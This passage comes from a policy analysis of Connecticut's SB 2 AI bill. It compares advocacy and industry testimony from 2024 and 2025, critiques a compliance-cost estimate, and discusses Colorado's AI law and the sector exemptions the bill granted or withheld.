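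The employer in the earlier example uses software that scores résumés and rejects everyone below a cut-off. This software meets the main definition because it makes a hiring decision. But the employer could argue that comparing scores with a cut-off is a "narrow procedural step", a phrase the bill did not define. The exception's limit would not help the applicants, because nobody had assessed the résumés before the software did.

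If the argument succeeded, the employer would owe applicants no notice, explanation or chance to correct their data, and would not need an impact assessment. The burden of proof would probably not help applicants either, because the bill made companies prove that they qualified for the exemptions in section 8, such as the one for HIPAA, but this exception was in section 1.

A court might well have rejected the argument, because the bill expressly listed hiring as a consequential decision. But the employer would have made the first judgment, and applicants who received no notice would have had little reason to challenge it.

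The Connecticut General Assembly's substitute largely closed this gap. It gave examples of narrow tasks, such as sorting documents into categories and finding duplicate applications. It also withdrew the exception from any system that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the bill would have covered the employer's software.

Another gap was that an AI output did not count as a substantial factor if a person had "meaningfully considered" the data and had authority to change the result. An employer could have a recruiter approve the software's rejections and claim that this was meaningful review. Consumer Reports thought human involvement should not exempt a system at all, because people tend to defer to automated recommendations even when they suspect a malfunction.

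### Requests in 2024 and 2025

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Consumer Reports asked for stronger rules in both years. The table compares their main requests with the 2025 substitute. The 2024 column draws on the center's letter and Consumer Reports' published summary of its own testimony. The 2025 column draws on the joint statement, Consumer Reports' letter and the staff summary of the center's testimony, so it may omit some of the center's requests.

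| Request | 2024 | 2025 | Met by the 2025 substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider definition of covered systems | Both | Both | Partly: "substantial factor" instead of "controlling factor" |
| Detailed notice before a decision | Center for Democracy & Technology | Both | No |
| Specific explanation after a decision | Both | Both | Partly: a "high-level statement" of reasons |
| Reliance on existing discrimination law | Center for Democracy & Technology | Not recorded | Mostly |
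| Independent impact assessments | Center for Democracy & Technology | Not recorded | No |
| Duty to fix discrimination that is found | Center for Democracy & Technology | Both | No |
| No presumption of reasonable care | Center for Democracy & Technology | Both | No, but limited to the attorney general's cases |
| No cure provision | Center for Democracy & Technology | Consumer Reports | No |
| Private right of action | Both | Both | No |

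The 2025 hearing text already contained most of the gains in the table. It also required companies to send notices directly to consumers and dropped an exception for "confidential or proprietary information" that the center had criticized.

The clearest concession to these groups after the 2025 hearing was the change to the narrow-task exception. But the substitute also went against them by requiring only a "high-level" explanation of an adverse decision and extending exemptions to some telehealth services and mortgage lenders.

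Consumer Reports asked in 2024 for a broader duty of care on developers, and in 2025 it wanted to replace that duty with a ban. The center had instead advised the committee in 2024 to consult further, even if that meant waiting until the next session.

The disclosure, correction and appeal rights stayed in the bill longer than the rules on discrimination. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the bill as amended by the Senate in May 2025 still lists all three rights.

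### Was the 2025 draft broader or weaker?

Two witnesses gave seemingly opposite accounts of how the bill had changed. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called the 2025 draft "significantly more expansive" than the version the Senate passed in 2024. David Deroches of the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information, an open-government group, said it "weakens protections on consumers".

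Rice was measuring the bill's scope, or how many technologies and companies it regulated. Rice (2024) writes in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* that the earlier Senate version left recommendations on general-purpose AI models to a working group. The 2025 hearing text instead required most developers of these models to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy, even if nobody used the model for consequential decisions. This departed from the "risk-based approach" that Rice had praised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*.

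Deroches judged the rules by how much they would protect consumers and reveal to the public. He objected to the narrower definition of algorithmic discrimination, the smaller number of public disclosures, and the 1,000-person threshold for reporting discrimination, which he thought developers could exploit to keep discriminating indefinitely. The state's Freedom of Information Commission suggested publishing information about high-risk systems on the state's open data website.

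Both witnesses had a point, because a bill can cover more companies while demanding less of them. But Deroches' account of weaker protection left out the new rights to an explanation and a correction. The comparison also depends on which 2024 version one uses, since Rice's summary shows that the Senate version already included a right of appeal.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, which wanted a stronger bill, had asked the committee in 2024 to drop the old definition of discrimination because neither the bill nor existing discrimination law defined "unjustified" treatment.

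The substitute did more to address Rice's complaint than Deroches'. It limited the rules for general-purpose models to models that a high-risk system could use, and removed the requirement for a copyright policy. It kept the narrower definition and the 1,000-person threshold.

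## The case against the bill and the requests for exemption

Most business witnesses in 2025 wanted the committee to narrow SB 2's wording or exempt their own industry, not drop the bill. A smaller group, including the R Street Institute, Chamber of Progress and the Yankee Institute, thought the state should not write separate rules for AI companies. Daniel O'Keefe, the economic development commissioner, took the same view of the bill's first ten sections, though he supported the aims of its programs to promote AI.

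### Existing discrimination law

The opponents' main legal argument was that discrimination by software is already illegal. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, pointed to civil rights laws on employment, housing and public accommodations, and to the state's penalties for unfair and deceptive business practices. None of these laws exempts AI. Thierer wanted Connecticut to enforce them first and add to them only if gaps appeared. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's report, O'Keefe also considered SB 2's anti-discrimination rules unnecessary and feared "an unintended chilling effect".

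This argument was stronger in 2025 than it would have been in 2024, because the new definition covered only "unlawful" treatment and the bill no longer reached discrimination that other laws allowed. The bill added duties to look for discrimination and to tell people when a company used AI on them. Consumer Reports, by contrast, told the committee that the state needed legislation to "patch" its consumer protection and civil rights laws for AI. Thierer's approach depends on someone discovering the harm, and his testimony does not explain how a rejected applicant would discover it.

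Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, also preferred to strengthen existing civil rights law. It argued that people cannot always tell whether a tool or a person caused a discriminatory result. Its *Please oppose SB 936 and protect AI innovation in Maryland* (2025), a letter about a similar bill sent the day after the Connecticut hearing, explained that the bias may come from the training data or from an employee who approves the tool's output without checking it. But the same difficulty arises under existing law, and SB 2's records of a system's data, testing and outputs would have made the cause easier to trace.

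### Compliance costs and the $224 million estimate

The only estimate of total compliance costs in the joint favorable report comes from Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, who put them at about $224 million. Staff mention that she detailed her steps but do not repeat them. Her Maryland letter does, and it arrives at $285 million:

1. The US market for AI is worth $66.2 billion.
2. Maryland accounts for 2.5 percent of the country's online searches for AI, so its share of the market is about $1.66 billion.
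3. Compliance costs 17.22 percent of that, or about $285 million.

If January used the same method for Connecticut, a total of $224 million implies that the state accounts for just under 2 percent of AI searches.

The estimate relies on searches, which measure curiosity about AI rather than how much of it companies build or use. O'Keefe told reporters that Connecticut has 1 percent of the US population, and using that share instead would cut the estimate to about $114 million. The market figure also includes every kind of AI, while most of SB 2's duties applied only to high-risk systems.

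The third step has the most serious flaw. The 17.22 percent comes from a study of the EU's AI Act for the European Commission, and it is a percentage of the cost of building an AI tool, but Chamber of Progress applied it to the size of the market. If a company spends $1 million building a tool and sells $10 million worth of it, the study's ratio gives a compliance cost of $172,200, while the Chamber of Progress method gives $1.72 million. The study also priced requirements for accuracy and robustness that SB 2 did not impose as such.

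The method could also miss some costs, because an employer's spending on notices and appeals depends on how many people apply, not on the price of the software. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, which makes it a poor guide to what SB 2 would have cost. Chamber of Progress nevertheless used similar figures elsewhere, including $290 million for a Virginia bill, as CIO Dive reported.

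Other witnesses described the burden without estimating a total. Chris Davis of CBIA, the state business association, told the committee that many small firms lacked the time and money to comply and might give up useful AI tools instead, according to the Hartford Business Journal. CBIA claimed that an ordinary hiring process could require separate impact assessments for job boards, salary tools, résumé parsers and interview scheduling. This was probably an exaggeration, because a scheduling tool that does not affect who gets the job would not be high-risk, and the General Assembly's substitute bill let one assessment cover a comparable set of systems. CBIA had a stronger complaint that the bill did not guarantee money to help small businesses comply, since the attorney general had to run an assistance program for them only "within available appropriations".

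The Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than 550 businesses, called the bill's documentation and disclosure requirements too onerous for many small firms. Several sentences in its letter, including one on the "broad and equitable distribution" of innovations, closely match the Chamber of Progress letter to Maryland. The two groups probably drew on a common text, so the letter is not entirely independent evidence.

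Timothy Anop of the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut, argued that the market could regulate itself and that the state should reward voluntary compliance. He and O'Keefe warned that companies might leave the state, but the staff summaries do not mention any company that planned to leave.

Matthew Wallace, the chief executive of VRSim, a small Connecticut company, gave the clearest reply on costs. He assessed AI testing costs in his testimony and said the bill kept extra costs low by requiring tests only for bias. His company also stood to gain from the bill, since he wanted state funding and infrastructure for small AI businesses.

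VRSim's operations manager, David Zboray, argued that without clear rules a few tech giants would take over the AI sector. He did not discuss the company's own costs. Thierer predicted instead that only the largest companies could afford to comply with SB 2. He quoted an analyst at a venture capital firm who said that some startups do not have a full-time lawyer. Neither Zboray nor Thierer cited evidence from a place where such a law was in force.

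In a fiscal note on a 2024 version of the bill, the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) estimated that the attorney general would need up to seven more employees, which would cost the state about $0.9 million a year.

### Federal or regional rules

In 2024 Christopher Gilrein of TechNet asked the committee to postpone the rules for companies until the next session. Gilrein had served on the legislature's AI working group, which had not agreed on private-sector rules. According to CBIA, he argued that federal agencies were already studying the same issues under a White House executive order, and that Connecticut's standards might conflict with theirs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked the House Speaker in April to allow more time. The Consumer Technology Association, which wanted national rules, warned that states with laws like SB 2 would score lower in its 2025 innovation rankings.

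The federal process did not turn out as TechNet had hoped. CIO Dive reported that the Trump administration revoked earlier AI policies soon after taking office in January 2025 and told agencies to remove obstacles to AI innovation.

At the 2025 hearing, O'Keefe still considered federal standards ideal, but proposed common rules among neighboring states as the next best option. "We're too early here," he told CT Mirror. Martin Looney, the Senate's Democratic leader, replied that the 2024 election had made federal action impossible for four years, which left the matter to the states. O'Keefe did not dispute Looney's point about federal action, but objected that too few other states had joined in for tech companies to pay attention.

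O'Keefe's concern about Connecticut acting alone was reasonable for a small state, but BSA, the software trade group, noted that the state's lawmakers were sharing information with their counterparts elsewhere. BSA also wanted consistent rules. Colorado had already passed a similar law.

### Colorado's law

Thierer used Colorado's AI law as his main warning. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but said he was concerned about its effect on the technology industry and called for a national approach. A state task force then looked for ways to fix the law. Thierer told the Connecticut committee that the task force had identified many disagreements but resolved none of them.

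Colorado's law never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the new law as narrower, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

The replacement still regulates companies that build or use AI for important decisions. A company must tell people before it uses the technology in such a decision (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). If the result is unfavorable, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role, and to tell the person how to request a human review. People can also correct wrong data. As under SB 2, people cannot sue under the law itself, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation, though Colorado allows this only until 2030. Banks are also covered and must show customers the data that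 AI used to deny them a loan or account, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

The dispute in Colorado continues. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state had suspended enforcement after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the original law in April. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the compliance deadline. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules and for a published analysis of their costs.

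Thierer was right that Colorado's first law would be hard to carry out. But it provides little evidence about whether such a law drives companies away, because companies never had to comply with it. Colorado also did not adopt his alternative of relying on existing law. Its new law gives people a broader right to appeal than SB 2 would have, since SB 2 allowed an appeal only if a decision rested on inaccurate data.

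### Definitions and duties

Several industry groups accepted the idea of regulating high-risk AI but objected to how the bill did it. CCIA's *S.B. 2* (2024) welcomed the risk-based approach, but the association, which represents communications and technology firms, wanted a tighter definition of AI and protection for compliant companies when a user misused a general-purpose system.

In 2025, BSA and Workday both supported risk management programs and impact assessments, or the duties of care behind them. BSA also favored leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. In a letter to Maroney the day before the hearing, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) accepted the presumption of reasonable care and the right to cure, but wanted more time to fix violations.

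The State Privacy and Security Coalition and the American Staffing Association opposed the bill but proposed detailed changes. The coalition wanted the bill to treat a system as high-risk only if no human reviewed its decisions. This change would have excluded many hiring tools from the bill, including those whose recommendations a recruiter approves with little thought.

The staffing association's requests would have removed much of what the bill offered job applicants. The association asked the committee to delete the notices before and after a decision, calling it "impossible" to notify everyone whose résumé an automated system had screened. That claim is hard to believe when people apply directly, because they normally leave contact details and an agency could automate the message. It is more plausible when an agency searches a large database of people who have not applied for the job.

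The association also wanted staffing firms exempted from impact assessments, because they have little insight into how their tools work. Workday, which sells such tools, objected to putting all the responsibility on developers and said they often cannot see customers' data once a system is in use. Staff apparently attributed Workday's requests to Accenture by mistake. Developers and deployers each had information the other lacked, which was a reason to require them to share it. The Connecticut General Assembly's substitute required developers to supply what deployers needed for an assessment, as far as feasible, and limited the assessment to what the deployer could reasonably know. A deployer could also contract with the developer to take over most of its duties, under certain conditions.

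The committee did little for these groups in 2024. TechNet had asked for a delay, but the substitute bill kept the rules and added the Department of Consumer Protection and the human rights commission as enforcement agencies, according to CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024). The substitute also added requirements to label synthetic content.

Industry got more from the 2025 substitute, mainly narrower rules for general-purpose models. But the substitute kept the integrator category, which the coalition and the Consumer Technology Association both disliked, and the yearly impact assessments. It also kept the right to examine personal data, which the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association had wanted to delete, arguing that it conflicted with the state's data privacy law. CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025) acknowledged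 that the terms were clearer but still called the requirements costly.

### Hospitals, insurers, banks and colleges

The Connecticut Hospital Association hardened its position between the two hearings. In 2024 it had "concerns" and asked the committee to exempt health care or, failing that, to say more clearly when the bill applied. It feared that the bill would confuse illegal discrimination with legitimate medical use of demographic data, and it pointed out that federal agencies already oversee medical devices and the software that helps doctors make decisions. Its claim that SB 2 essentially gave the attorney general "pre-approval powers" was overstated, because companies had to keep records and report problems but did not need permission to use a system.

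The 2025 bill addressed part of this complaint by limiting algorithmic discrimination to unlawful treatment. Even so, the Connecticut Hospital Association, which had previously offered clarification as an alternative, now opposed the bill outright. It said the bill would interfere with five uses of AI: finding abnormalities in medical images, preventing the theft of drugs, scheduling patients, managing medication and training students with simulated patients. Scheduling is a stronger example than some of the others, since a system that predicts missed appointments could affect who gets to see a doctor. Simulated patients do not decide anyone's access to care, and the bill exempted devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved.

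The association was right that the health care exemption was confusing. In the substitute, it covered organizations subject to the health privacy law HIPAA that provide AI recommendations, if a health care provider must act on the recommendations and they "are not considered to be high risk". This could exempt a hospital from the whole bill if it provides any such recommendations, or it could exempt only the recommendations themselves. The narrower exemption would change little, because most of the bill's duties did not apply to low-risk systems anyway. This ambiguity may explain why LeadingAge Connecticut thanked the committee for an exemption that hospitals considered inadequate.

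Hartford HealthCare made a more limited request than the association. Its adviser Rocco Orlando suggested that the bill require health systems to inventory and monitor their AI, then exempt those that did. He also wanted an exemption from the rules on consequential decisions for organizations that keep a human involved. He accepted that some medical algorithms would inevitably show bias and asked for a more nuanced approach to it.

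Insurers already had an arrangement like the one Orlando wanted. The three property and casualty associations told the committee that Connecticut's insurance department had issued a bulletin on AI, based on a national model. Under the General Assembly's substitute bill, an insurer complied with SB 2 if it kept a written AI program that met the insurance commissioner's requirements. Banks faced stricter terms because their regulators' rules had to be at least as stringent as SB 2 and require regular audits for discrimination.

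The table compares the main requests with the 2025 substitute. Some of the exemptions were already in the hearing text.

| Group | Request | 2025 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Exempt health care uses of AI | Partial and unclear exemption |
| AdvaMed (medical devices) | Exempt clinical research and decisions with human oversight | Exemption for some research; meaningful human review could take a system out of the high-risk category |
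| Health insurers | Extend the HIPAA exemption to them | Same terms as other insurers |
| Banks | Exempt institutions that regulators already examine | Only if the regulators' AI rules are equivalent |
| Independent colleges | Exempt higher education | No general exemption |
| Small businesses | Exempt them from sections 1–10 | No exemption, but help with compliance |

The colleges had a weaker case for exemption than the banks or insurers. Jennifer Widness of the Connecticut Conference of Independent Colleges cited the cost of compliance and the difficulty of working out which rules applied to different groups on a campus. According to the staff summary, she did not name another regulator that checks admissions software for bias.

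Advocacy groups called industry-wide exemptions too broad. The bank clause best addressed that criticism, because it exempted companies only where another regulator imposed equivalent protection. The insurance clause had no such test and left the standard to the commissioner.

The Senate's May 2025 amendment removed many of the rules for developers, integrators and deployers, as well as the rules for general-purpose AI, but it also removed every exemption except the one for HIPAA, according to CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025). Businesses without that exemption, whatever their industry, would have had to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system. After the bill failed in the House, CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* quoted Davis as saying that the state's discrimination laws already gave consumers significant protection.

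### Synthetic intimate images

The proposal to make it a crime to spread synthetic intimate images had wide support, including from CBIA and the teachers' union AFT. CCIA had praised the 2024 version as a model for other states because it extended an existing law on intimate images to cover those made with AI.

Two organizations objected in 2025. John DelBarba of the public defender's office opposed making it a felony to send such an image to more than one person. He argued that the section was vague, that courts might apply it unevenly and that it raised First Amendment problems. His office offered to help draft a replacement. The ACLU of Connecticut shared the First Amendment concerns but proposed changes instead of asking the committee to delete the section.

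The committee kept the crime in its substitute, including a felony for some kinds of wider distribution, the feature DelBarba had singled out.
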